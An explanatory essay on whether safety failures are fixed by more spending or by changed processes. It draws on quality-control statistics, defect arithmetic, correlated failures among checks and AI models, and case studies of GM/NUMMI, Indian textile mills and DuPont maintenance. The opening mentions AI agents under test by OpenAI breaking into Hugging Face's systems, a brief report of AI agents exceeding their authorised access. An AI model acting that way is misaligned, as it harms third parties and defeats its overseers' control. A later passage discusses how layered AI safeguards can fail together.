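# Whether safety failures in AI development are fixed by spending more or by changing development and testing processes

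## What spending and process change each do to defects

When a product or system fails and endangers people, the organisation behind it can spend more on safety, change how it builds and tests, slow down, or combine these. Engineers and statisticians have argued over these responses since the 1920s, first about factories and later about software. The choice became pressing for AI developers in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After such a failure, people want to know which response removes the cause, how to tell, and when a shortage of money was itself the cause.

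A defect is a fault that makes a product or system behave in a way its makers did not intend. An escaped defect is one that gets past every check and into use. Capacity spending pays for more people, equipment, computing power or inspection without changing how the work is done. Process change is a change in how people design, build, test, approve or stop work. Pacing means slowing or delaying development so that safety work can catch up.

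Spending, process change and pacing overlap. Process change costs money, since someone has to design the new procedure and train people in it, and a budget increase can pay for that. Pacing costs revenue, and the time it frees can go into either of the other two. The amount spent therefore doesn't show whether the process has changed, which depends on whether people work differently afterwards. A new rule on who signs off a release may cost almost nothing, while a large order of computers may only be used to run the old tests more often.

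A single safety failure can have some causes that spending would fix and others that it wouldn't. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation in children's hospital units, describes a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine. The second nurse often followed the first one's check instead of making her own, partly because the nurses lacked people and time, and partly because they thought familiar drugs didn't need a second check. Hiring more staff would address the shortage but wouldn't change that belief.

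### Special and common causes

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs distinguished two sources of variation in a process's output. Special causes, such as a chipped tool or a bad batch of steel, are particular to a time or place. Common causes affect everything the process makes, and include ambiguous drawings and machines that cannot hold the required tolerance.

Shewhart's control chart helps distinguish a process's normal variation from a problem on a particular day. An inspector plots the number of defective parts each day, with a line at the average and limits on either side, conventionally three standard deviations away. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts a day and 5% are defective. The average is 50, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, and the limits fall near 29 and 71. A day with 65 defective parts is within the limits, so a search for what went wrong that day probably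 won't find a real cause. A day with 90 is far enough above the upper limit to justify a search.

In *Report to Management*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1972) told a large company that common causes are "faults of the system" which "stay there until removed by management". A worker with a chart can correct a special cause himself, but not the drawing or the quality of the material that reaches him. Deming's remedies include more uniform materials, better maintenance and a change in the process or its sequence, some of which are expensive. He criticised how the company used its money, writing, "You spend money on quality control, but ineffectively." The company had a department that stopped bad carloads from leaving the plant, and a slogan on every wall, but no organised way of making fewer bad carloads.

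Blaming the operator for variation that has a common cause can increase the variation. Suppose a machine's output varies at random around its setting, and the operator, told to do better, responds to each part's error by shifting the setting the same amount in the opposite direction. Each part's total error is then its own random error minus the previous part's random error. Because the random errors are independent, the adjustments double the variance. This example is the simplest case of Deming's warning that confusing common and special causes raises both variability and cost.

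Adding people doesn't lower the defect rate when the process causes the defects. If an ambiguous drawing makes 5% of parts defective, a new worker using the same drawing will also make 5% of his parts defective. Extra inspectors may catch more defective parts before they leave the factory, but they don't reduce the number produced.

Deming's best-known figure comes from *Out of the Crisis* (1986), which, as quoted in Quality Digest, attributes 94% of troubles and possibilities for improvement to the system. Change Academy's *Should we say it again?* gives the full sentence, which prefaces the figures with "in my experience" and attributes the other 6% to special causes. The 94% is a guess based on his experience, so it isn't a sound base rate for a new kind of failure. Control charts are also limited because they need many outputs. A factory with 50 bad parts a day has enough data for a baseline,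 but a company with one catastrophe has a single data point and must look instead at near misses or at how often the same weakness turns up in testing.

### Prevention, appraisal and the price of failure

Quality accountants sort the costs of defects by when the money is spent. Austenfeld's *The Cost of Quality* gives the standard scheme, which has four categories. Prevention costs are spending on work that stops defects from being made, such as training, quality planning and design reviews. Appraisal costs are spending on inspections, tests and audits to find defects afterwards. Internal failure costs are the scrap and rework when a company finds a defect before delivery, and external failure costs are the recalls, warranty claims and lost customers when it does not. A version with three categories dates from 1945. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, credits Armand Feigenbaum, a quality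 manager at General Electric, with the first text to use all four.

Two of the scheme's best-known users gave different answers to the question of how much quality is worth buying. In the model of Joseph Juran, an engineer and consultant, failure costs fall as quality rises, but prevention and appraisal costs rise, so total cost is lowest somewhere short of perfection. Philip Crosby, who had come across General Electric's figures at a seminar in the late 1950s, became known for the phrase "Quality is Free". Quality Magazine compares the two and takes a middle position, that quality is not quite free but prevention is the cheapest way to achieve it.

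The stronger objection to Juran's optimum came from people who tried to locate it. According to Quality Digest's *Quality Management*, Bruce Hoadley of Bell Laboratories and others began repeatedly finding cases in the early 1980s in which a process change altered the shape of the cost curves and moved the optimum dramatically. This largely resolves the dispute. If the process stays the same, spending on capacity moves a company along its curve, and returns diminish much as Juran drew them. A successful process change puts the company on a different curve, where Crosby's slogan may be true. But neither man's argument guarantees safety, because if the harm from an escaped defect falls mainly on outsiders, the level of quality that minimises the company's own costs can be far too low for everyone else.

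### The arithmetic of escaped defects

What each response buys can be worked out from one formula:

escaped defects = defects made × (1 − catch rate of check 1) × (1 − catch rate of check 2) × … and so on over all checks

Prevention lowers the number of defects made, and appraisal adds checks or improves their catch rates. A check's catch rate is the share of the defects reaching it that it finds. If 1,000 defects go through two independent checks that each catch 60%, 160 remain undetected.

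| What the organisation does | Calculation | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the two checks | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 160 |
| Adds a third independent check of the same quality | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 64 |
| Halves the defects made, keeps two checks | 500 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 80 |
| Adds a third check that misses exactly what the first two miss | 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 | 160 |

The extra check does better here than halving the defects, so the formula alone does not support the view that prevention always works better. But the check in the bottom row, which misses only those 160 defects, adds nothing, because the existing checks between them already find every defect it can find. On its own it would catch 840 of the original 1,000 defects, or 84%. That is well above the rate of either existing check, so a manager choosing by test scores would buy it.

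Preventing defects can also fail to reduce the number that escape. Halving the defects made, from 1,000 to 500, cuts escapes from 160 to 80 only if the prevented defects were as likely to be caught as the rest. If all 500 come from the 840 that the two checks would have caught, the company saves on rework, but 160 defects still reach customers.

Jones (2011), *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, provides realistic magnitudes from more than 13,000 software projects, though the data are the author's own and he is a consultant in the field. By his figures, American projects remove an average of about 85% of defects before delivery. Most kinds of testing catch fewer than half of the defects present, while formal inspections, in which colleagues read through a design or code before anyone runs it, average around 85%. One of his examples has 5,000 defects and four rounds of testing with catch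 rates of 38%, 40%, 35% and 42%. The formula gives about 700 remaining defects. An inspection that catches 85% before the same four rounds would leave about 105. Jones assumes that a better development method would produce a tenth fewer defects in the first place, which would reduce the 105 to about 95.

On these numbers, a good check accounts for most of the reduction in defects. Adding hours to an inspection the company already runs would be capacity spending, while introducing inspection where there was none is a process change, even though the money goes to appraisal. The calculation also assumes that the tests catch the same share of whatever defects the inspection misses, which is not true in the bottom row of the table.

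Catch rates are hard to know. Jones estimates them by counting the defects customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 defects and customers reported 10, the rate was 90%. Slides for a software course at the Rochester Institute of Technology include the caution that only detected defects can be counted. Defects that nobody has noticed yet therefore make the checks look better than they are.

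### Checks that fail together

The classic test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. Like a chain of checks, it relies on one version being right where another is wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, then ran each on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But there were many more inputs on which multiple programs failed than would be expected if the failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Although the students had worked separately, they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of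 the problem were hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Among 48 accepted programs, they counted 429 inputs on which two or more failed together, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which is a common cause in Shewhart's sense. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

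Most real checks fall between the two cases in the table, where the third check is either fully independent or worthless. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of independence voting delivers in practice, using twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs delivered 0.43 of the gain that independent programs would have given, and voting among five delivered 0.44. The fraction was less than 0.3 when a single model had written all the programs. Buying programs from different models therefore helped more than buying several from the same model.

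Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain part of that shortfall, but the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so shared errors must explain much of it.

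People who check one another's work have the same difficulty. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors, so the hospitals were paying for a second check that added little.

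Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten AI safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures coincide perfectly. Testing cannot show which end of that range a very reliable system is near, because, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates such systems need. Adding a check helps to the extent that it finds what the existing ones miss. An organisation that multiplies its checks' failure rates together without evidence of independence is overstating its safety, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

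### Four diagnoses

An investigator can attribute a safety failure to too few resources, a faulty process, too fast a pace or missing knowledge. These causes need different remedies, and evidence can help distinguish them, though it is rarely complete.

If a defect escaped because resources were too few, the people doing the work knew what was needed and could not get it. There should be requests for staff, parts or computing time that managers turned down, and the relevant check should have caught the defect wherever somebody had the means to run it. In that case, spending more without changing methods should reduce escaped defects. Rich organisations can fail in this way too. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, including performance, and they count unwillingness to accept that loss alongside inability.

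A defect caused by a faulty process continues at about the same rate after staff and budgets change. It declines when the process changes, even if headcount and schedule stay the same. Cases where only the process changed are the most useful evidence, because a reform that coincides with a large budget increase does little to show which of the two made the difference.

Pace is hard to separate from resources, since ten people with one month have the same working hours as five people with two. One way to distinguish them is to see whether delay alone helps. Pace is the likely problem if staff skip or shorten checks as a release date approaches, but run them properly when the date moves and nobody is added. The same is true if a test takes three months however many people are hired. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in AI capability among the conditions under which safeguards fail,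 because a method adequate for one system may not be adequate for its successor. Pace can also cause a process fault. In the capability trap, which DuPont's maintenance budget illustrates, people under pressure work harder and give less time to improvement, so performance declines.

When the cause is missing knowledge, staff ran the right checks in full, but the defect passed because nobody knew how to find or prevent it. Competitors with more money and slower schedules should then have the same defect. Extra money and time will help only if they go into research rather than more rounds of the existing checks. Dung and Mai consider this a real possibility for AI, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. However, the people responsible for a failure have a reason to blame missing knowledge, so it is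 important to check whether anyone had described the weakness beforehand.

Organisations in trouble seldom try one remedy at a time, which is sensible but makes it hard to tell which remedy worked. *Interventions to Reduce Medication Dispensing, Administration, and Monitoring Errors* includes a children's ward in Turkey that put up written alerts, gave armbands to the nurses preparing medicines, had the pharmacy deliver earlier, issued guidelines and raised the number of nurses per patient. Errors fell from 28.17% of observed doses to 21.44%. The investigators thought workload was the leading cause, and they may have been right, but to show it the ward would have had to add the nurses first and wait before changing anything else.

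## General Motors, Toyota and a trial in Indian weaving mills

In the early 1980s General Motors (GM), the world's largest carmaker, was losing American customers to Japanese companies whose cars cost less to build and were more reliable. GM tried both spending more and changing how work was done at about the same time. It bought robots and computers for many of its own factories. It also formed a partnership with Toyota, which reopened a closed GM plant in California with mostly the same workers but a different way of working.

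### What GM bought

GM's managers spent the 1970s blaming Japanese success on low wages, so they saw replacing workers with machines as the answer. American carmakers hoped robots would solve both their quality and productivity problems, according to WardsAuto's *History of Automotive Boondoggles* (2012). Roger Smith, who became GM's chief executive in 1981, led the company's automation programme.

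Published totals for GM's spending range from $35 billion to $90 billion, partly because they cover different years and purchases. The best-supported figure, from Helper and Henderson's *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (2014), is over $45 billion between 1980 and 1985, which was more than the combined stock market value of Toyota and Honda. GM spent less than that on its factories, because the total covers acquisitions as well as automation, including $5 billion for Hughes Aircraft.

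Some of the other totals look too high. *Rosie the Robot* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that GM spent $35 billion in three years on "lights-out" factories, which would run without people. That exceeds GM's whole capital budget, which *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) put at no more than $10 billion to $11 billion a year, or at most $33 billion over three years. The $90 billion in *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (Lean Blog, 2016) covers both the 1980s and 1990s.

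The usual example of the programme is the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 and cost $500 million. The University of Texas page *GM's Plants*, which relies on press reports, lists 260 robots and 50 automatically guided vehicles. A companion page, *Results*, describes robots that dismembered each other, smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and fitted the wrong equipment. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots soon enough. GM had paid for equipment that could detect faults but had not given anyone time to act on them. These accounts are second-hand, but by late 1986 GM was delaying, shrinking or cancelling several of its high-technology projects.

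GM's share of the American market fell from 48% to 36% while Smith ran the company, according to Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail*. That doesn't prove the robots made things worse, because market share also depended on styling and price, and it might have fallen further without the robots. A plant that improved without them is better evidence.

### The reopened plant at Fremont

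GM closed its assembly plant at Fremont, California, in 1982. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) draws on interviews with managers, workers and union officials to describe the plant before and after the closure. The old plant had absenteeism of about 25%, more than 700 unresolved grievances and some of the worst productivity and quality in the company. In 1984 a joint venture between GM and Toyota, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), took over the site. Toyota ran the factory and designed its main product, a Corolla that GM sold as the Chevrolet Nova.

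About 85% of the first 2,200 hourly workers came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership. NUMMI had 170 robots in its body shop, but Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager there, estimated that the plant was 10 to 20% less automated than a typical GM plant making compact cars.

On GM's traditional lines, a worker repeated one small task, such as screwing in several bolts, every minute or so, and a separate quality department inspected the cars at the end of the line. At NUMMI, a worker who saw a fault pulled a cord, and the team leader came over to help. If they dealt with the fault before the next car was due in the team's space, they pulled the cord again and the line kept moving. Otherwise it stopped. Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing, estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line was stopped for about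 30 minutes a shift. He used the gradual fall in both numbers as a measure of quality.

The cord changed decision rights, the rules on who may stop, continue or approve work. Helper and Henderson cite an estimate that stopping the line for a popular model costs up to $10,000 a minute in lost profit. NUMMI's stoppages must have cost far less, because the Nova sold poorly and the plant had spare capacity. That probably made it easier for managers to tolerate stoppages. Even so, Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissenting group in the union, complained that supervisors were restarting the line at once, sometimes without asking why a worker had pulled the cord. Adler's later interviews suggested that this problem was temporary.

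Standardised work means that everyone who does a job uses the same sequence of movements. GM had standards too, but mostly on paper. Joel Smith, a regional representative of the union, described how an industrial engineer would work out a method in his office, the foreman would change it, and the worker would do the job however he could. The old plant employed 82 industrial engineers, while NUMMI had none setting methods. Its team members timed each other with stopwatches, broke the best performance into small steps and tried to improve each one. They then agreed on a version with the other shift, and everyone had to follow it until the teams changed it.

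A shared method makes a defect easier to trace to its cause. If some doors leak and each worker fits them in his own way, the fault may lie in the doors, the tools or any of the workers' methods. The team can largely rule out differences between workers if they all fit doors the same way, which leaves the doors, the tools and the shared method to examine.

NUMMI taught all its workers to solve problems by defining the problem, analysing it, listing possible solutions, choosing one, putting it into practice and evaluating the result. One team in the stamping department, where presses form the body panels, sorted 200 or 300 stoppages by cause to see which causes mattered most. Bill Borton, the department's manager, said that output on its best line rose from 240 pieces an hour to almost 400 in two years, and he credited training and workers' suggestions with more than 90% of the increase. He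 put the scrap rate at 0.2%, against 3 or 4% in a typical GM plant. Borton was reporting on his own department, so his figures deserve some caution.

NUMMI also kept few parts in stock. A department made more only when the next department sent back a card, called a kanban, to replace what it had used. Suppose a plant fits 1,000 door handles a day, uses the oldest first, and notices a bad batch only when someone tries to fit one. By then up to 10,000 bad handles could be waiting if the plant holds ten working days' stock, but only up to 2,000 if it holds two days' stock. A large stock also lets workers throw out the bad handles and carry on with good ones, so nobody has to find out what went wrong, whereas with a small stock the line soon stops. But small stocks also mean that any problem earlier in production puts pressure on the workers, and NUMMI's critics in the union said that they ran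 out of parts two or three times a week.

These methods depended on job security, which cost NUMMI money. Workers had little reason to suggest ways of saving labour if a colleague would lose his job as a result, so NUMMI promised in its union contract to avoid layoffs unless its long-term survival was at stake. In 1987 poor sales left the plant with 264 more workers than it needed. It assigned some of them to improvement projects and to preparing a new model, and used the remaining slack to give everyone 128 hours of training. NUMMI had still not broken even in 1991, and it could hardly have kept its promise without owners who could afford it.

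### How much better NUMMI was

John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, compared four plants in 1986 while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He chose GM's Framingham, Massachusetts, plant because its product and technology were fairly similar to NUMMI's. He also included Toyota's Takaoka plant, the model for NUMMI. The figures for the old Fremont plant date from 1978.

| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
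|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours per car, corrected | 30.8 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Consumer Reports reliability index | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | several weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

The corrected hours allow for differences in car size, options, the number of welds, welding automation and workers' breaks. Adler prints 48.5 as the corrected total for the old Fremont plant, but its two components add up to 29.1, so the total appears to be a misprint.

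The table measures quality by how reliable the cars were for customers. Helper and Henderson report 130 assembly defects per 100 cars at Framingham and 45 at Takaoka. They also say NUMMI reached quality comparable to that of Toyota's Japanese plants, which agrees with the reliability index.

The correction reduces NUMMI's advantage over Framingham from 19.9 hours per car to 11.2, so nearly half of the apparent gap came from the car, the equipment and the breaks. Some of the rest came from harder work. Engineers at the old Fremont plant aimed to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every minute, while NUMMI's norm was closer to 57. That alone would cut the hours per car by about a fifth, and the corrected hours at Fremont fell by about a third. But harder work is a poor explanation for better quality, since people with less time to spare usually make more mistakes.

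Krafcik's comparison grew into an international study, and within eighteen months he had results for 38 plants (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). Plants that relied on a skilled and flexible workforce, as Toyota's did, used technology differently from traditional mass-production plants, needed far fewer hours per car and had far fewer defects.

By 1986 NUMMI was more productive than any other GM plant, although it had less automation than most comparable plants. So a lack of robots can't have been holding the other plants back. Robots may still have been useful. According to Hogan, Toyota's policy was to perfect small automated cells and expand them only gradually, and GM might have achieved more with its money if it had done the same.

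### Other explanations for the improvement

Besides new working methods, NUMMI had new managers, a new car and a workforce that had gone through three days of tests. Any of these other changes could account for some of the improvement.

Worker selection looks like the weakest of these explanations. Adler estimates that the tests eliminated only about 800 of the 3,200 applicants. The union helped choose the workers, and NUMMI hired well-known militants. About 2,500 of the laid-off workers never applied, but they probably had better prospects elsewhere, so their absence is unlikely to have improved the workforce.

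The rehired workers also had reason to fear unemployment, since about 40% of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still out of work at the end of 1983. Some of them told Adler that the fear of another closure kept them in line. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, replied that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without similar improvement, because their managers never changed their approach. Fear may have made workers more willing to try the new system, but it doesn't explain how they built better cars.

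The car's design is harder to rule out as an explanation for NUMMI's performance. Toyota was good at designing cars that were easy to build, and it had already worked out most of the Corolla's production problems in Japan. Adler argues that NUMMI came so close to Takaoka's performance that the design can't have been the only reason. But Takaoka was also building Toyota designs, so an easy design would have helped both plants, and their similar performance doesn't show how much was due to the design and how much to Toyota's methods.

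Later surveys suggest that the model and its parts affected quality a good deal. J.D. Power, a market research company, asked buyers about problems in the first 90 days. In 1989 it counted 117 per 100 NUMMI cars, when the industry average was 151. NUMMI then kept its production system but introduced a new model, the Geo Prizm, with several new American suppliers. The figure rose to 145 in 1990, slightly worse than average, and returned to 117 in 1991.

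NUMMI had both Toyota's methods and Toyota's managers, so its results can't show what the methods would have done alone. GM tried something close to that test at its plant in Van Nuys, California, where GM managers introduced parts of the NUMMI system. Helper and Henderson report that the plant improved much less than NUMMI, and it soon closed. Perhaps the methods needed Toyota's managers, or perhaps they work only as a complete set. Joel Smith took the second view, saying that people who copied one feature of NUMMI would probably see little effect.

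### The trial in India

A randomised trial in Indian textile mills, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), avoids most of these difficulties. The researchers gave free consulting on management practices to a randomly chosen group of plants and compared them with a control group. The trial ran from 2008 to 2011 and involved 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Because the choice was random, the researchers could not have favoured plants with better workers, better managers or an easier product. With only 17 firms, though, the groups could still have differed by luck.

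Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues had estimated the productivity gain at 11% in a 2011 version of the paper, so its size is less certain than its direction. The trial makes it more plausible that working methods caused much of the improvement at NUMMI, because quality also rose and inventories also fell in the mills, without a Toyota design or joint venture to explain it.

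The trial doesn't show that changing the process is a better use of money than adding capacity. To test that, the researchers would have needed a third group of mills with the same sum to spend on looms, staff or inspectors. The mills got the consulting free, but someone else had to pay for it. Like the surveys of car buyers, the trial measured everyday quality, so it is only indirect evidence about rare and dangerous failures.

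### Why they had not changed already

In NBER's *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues concluded that the mills had not adopted these profitable methods on their own mainly because they lacked information. Many firms had never heard of the practices, and others did not see how they would help. Consultants could supply that knowledge. Competition didn't drive the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because the better ones lacked the managerial time to expand and take their customers.

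GM didn't have that excuse for long. It had its own people inside NUMMI from 1984, and from 1985 it supplied data to the MIT study and attended its meetings. It also had money for experiments, including more than $5 billion for Saturn, a new subsidiary meant to reinvent how GM designed and built cars. Yet by Helper and Henderson's account, GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's techniques consistently, and Saturn, though successful in many ways, had little effect on the rest of the company. Surveys of car plants around the world by John Paul MacDuffie and others also found only a gradual move towards Toyota's system between 1986 and 1993.

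The delay was partly due to GM's managers failing to see what Toyota was doing. Decades of success in a market with little competition had inclined them to dismiss evidence that Toyota's factories were better. Once they accepted the evidence, they credited Toyota's tools, such as fixtures for changing press dies quickly. One vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew at once that this wouldn't work, because he could not photograph the workers' motivation or their relations with management.

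Helper and Henderson think the larger obstacle was the need for what economists call a relational contract, an understanding that the parties can't fully write down or enforce in court but keep because each expects to benefit from future dealings. The cord that stops the line depends on one because no rulebook can list every fault that justifies pulling it. A worker will pull it only if he trusts the supervisor not to punish him, and the supervisor has to trust him not to pull it just to get a rest.

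GM's history made that trust hard to build. In 1984 the company announced that it wanted to change its union contract to support teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. Local managers also had little reason to change, because GM judged results mainly by short-term financial figures. Helper and Henderson base this explanation on case histories, and they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish managers who could not see the problem from those who did not want to act on it. Some plainly did not want to act, including a plant manager who heard a presentation from Weller, a colleague GM had sent to spread NUMMI's methods, and then told him to leave the factory. When an interviewer later asked why the chief executive didn't fire managers who resisted a system that made better cars for less, Weller answered that GM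 was a big company and didn't work that way.

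## DuPont's maintenance budget and the capability trap

GM took more than 20 years to adopt the methods of a better plant that it part-owned. DuPont, the American chemical company, looked for better plants to learn from. It had a worldwide maintenance bill of $1.5 billion and had been comparing itself with other companies since 1986, according to Efficient Plant's *Assessing Maintenance Performance* (1997), co-written by a former member of DuPont's maintenance team.

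*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a 1991 in-house study that compared DuPont's maintenance with that of the chemical industry's best performers. DuPont spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, but its uptime, the share of the time its plants could run, was 10 to 15% lower. It had the most maintenance workers per dollar of plant value, yet its mechanics worked more overtime. It also held too many spare parts but still relied on expensive rush orders for critical ones.

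These figures don't show that the extra spending was useless. A plant with old equipment or corrosive chemicals will cost more to maintain and break down more often, however well its managers run it. Solomon's *The True Value of an Effective Maintenance Strategy*, from a company that sells such comparisons, reports a similar pattern across many plants, with the least reliable quarter spending four times more on maintenance. Unreliable plants may simply have to spend more, but DuPont still had to find out why its plants were unreliable.

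### How breakdowns crowd out planned maintenance

Planned maintenance means inspecting and repairing equipment before it fails. It is the easiest kind to postpone because the equipment is still running. When chemical companies cut costs after the 1973 oil crisis, their maintenance managers still had to fix whatever broke, so they cut planned work, training and equipment upgrades.

Some time later, more equipment broke down. Managers moved mechanics from planned work to repairs, so more faults grew into breakdowns. Because the plant ran less of the time, operators struggled to meet orders and became less willing to stop a working machine for maintenance. Breakdowns also added costs for overtime, rush orders and damage to nearby equipment, while lost production reduced revenue. A plant that cut maintenance to save money could therefore end up spending more than before.

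DuPont had already tried to escape the capability trap by funding planned maintenance. In his 1994 talk *The Manufacturing Game*, Winston Ledet, a manager on DuPont's corporate maintenance team, described separate programmes for planning jobs, scheduling them and inspecting equipment. Many plants gave these programmes adequate resources, expert advice and political support, but at some sites the gains soon disappeared. Similar efforts in the 1960s had ended after a few years, generally because managers moved the staff back to repair work.

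To find out why, the team spent a year building a computer model of a plant with 91 mechanics that ran at 83.5% of capacity. Moving seven mechanics into job planning raised simulated uptime by only 0.5%, because most of the work was emergency repairs that nobody could plan. Better scheduling added 0.8%. Inspecting equipment every two weeks instead of every twenty lowered uptime by 2.4%. The inspections took mechanics away from repairs, and many of the faults found went unrepaired because the plant had no good way to schedule the work. But the three programmes together raised uptime by 4.1%.

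In that simulation, extra inspection made the plant worse when nobody changed what happened after an inspector found a fault. The percentages depend on the team's assumptions, some of which were managers' estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the failure of the real programmes. The simulation still offers a plausible explanation for that failure, since DuPont had assigned each programme to a separate team even though each one depended on the others.

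### The game and the plants that used it

The team had trouble passing on what it had learned. When it showed managers the simulations, some asked, "did you really need a model to tell you that?" It had more success with a board game in which employees ran a plant that began with frequent breakdowns. Players who kept costs down and waited for things to break did well for a while, but then their uptime fell and their costs rose. Those who invested in planned maintenance did worse at first, because they had to take working machines out of service while still repairing broken ones, but they later overtook the others. The game compressed months of plant operations into a few hours, and a mechanic playing the plant manager might end up cutting maintenance too.

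By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had taken part in the workshops, where teams also chose real equipment problems to fix. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%. At those rates, three doublings would lengthen the time between failures by 40% at the adopting plants and 16% at the others.

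This comparison is useful because all the plants belonged to one company and faced similar conditions, but it wasn't a randomised trial like the one in the Indian mills. The programme could only start at a plant with enough willing people, so the plants that adopted it may already have had better managers or more cooperative workers.

The company-wide savings, which Repenning and Sterman put at more than $350 million a year, are harder to credit to the game. *Modeling Sustainable Organizational Change* (Ledet, Monus and colleagues, 2005) says that DuPont's cost drive began in 1985 and was already succeeding when the team created the game in 1991. Maintenance had cost about 3.3% of the plants' replacement value for ten years. The share began to fall in 1986 and reached 2.2% in 1994, so much of the saving probably came from earlier training in planned maintenance.

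The share rose again after 1994 and was still rising in 2005. Ledet and colleagues blame DuPont for letting the corporate maintenance team dissolve without making line managers responsible for its work. Repenning and Sterman point to company-wide cost cutting, which removed people from the programme once the problems had subsided. Both explanations could be true. Neither account covers what happened to breakdowns after 1994. Ledet and colleagues also say that nobody at DuPont claimed an improvement in safety.

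### The refinery at Lima

The results at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, lasted longer and did include safety. Cost cutting in the 1980s had left the refinery with more breakdowns and less planned maintenance, and by the early 1990s it was well behind other American refineries. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the game, and eventually 80% of employees took part. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had seen the same rise in the game, so they persisted.

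In 1996 BP announced that it would sell the refinery, and later that it would close it because no buyer had offered enough. The teams kept working. The average time between pump failures rose from 12 to 58 months, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. Safety incidents and lost hours fell by three quarters. The refining company Clark bought the refinery for $215 million in 1998 and kept it open.

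One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane as waste. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. The team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years, and most of the equipment was already on site, so neither money nor technical knowledge can have been the main obstacle. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the staff's belief that they had no time for improvements and couldn't make a difference.

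The threat of closure may explain some of the improvement, as it may have at NUMMI, but fear alone probably wouldn't have cut pump failures by four-fifths. After the sale, the programme's formal activities stopped and about 100 of the 458 employees left. The refinery was still improving when Ledet's group visited in 2003, though more slowly. People who valued clear procedures and precise repairs had taken over from those who had led the change.

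BP also used the game on its Andrew oil platform in the North Sea, where production efficiency rose from 58% to a peak of 95%. The crew then had to drill new wells and meet new requirements, so they could no longer remove faults as quickly, and efficiency fell back to its earlier level. The game evidently wasn't enough to sustain the improvement once expansion took up the crew's time.

### Working harder and working smarter

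Repenning and Sterman turned such cases into a general model. A process's output depends on the hours people spend producing and on its capability, which is the usable output per hour. Managers who want more output can press people to produce for longer or have them spend time on maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects. Longer production hours raise output immediately, but only for as long as the extra effort continues. Improvement work takes months or years to raise capability, but then every later hour yields more. Capability also declines without maintenance.

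Once people have no spare hours, they can produce more only by taking shortcuts, such as skipping maintenance or not documenting a design. Output rises at first because capability takes time to fall. When capability does fall, managers see a new shortfall and press harder, which leaves even less time for improvement. This cycle is called the capability trap. The same loop can also work in a company's favour, because better equipment frees time for further improvement.

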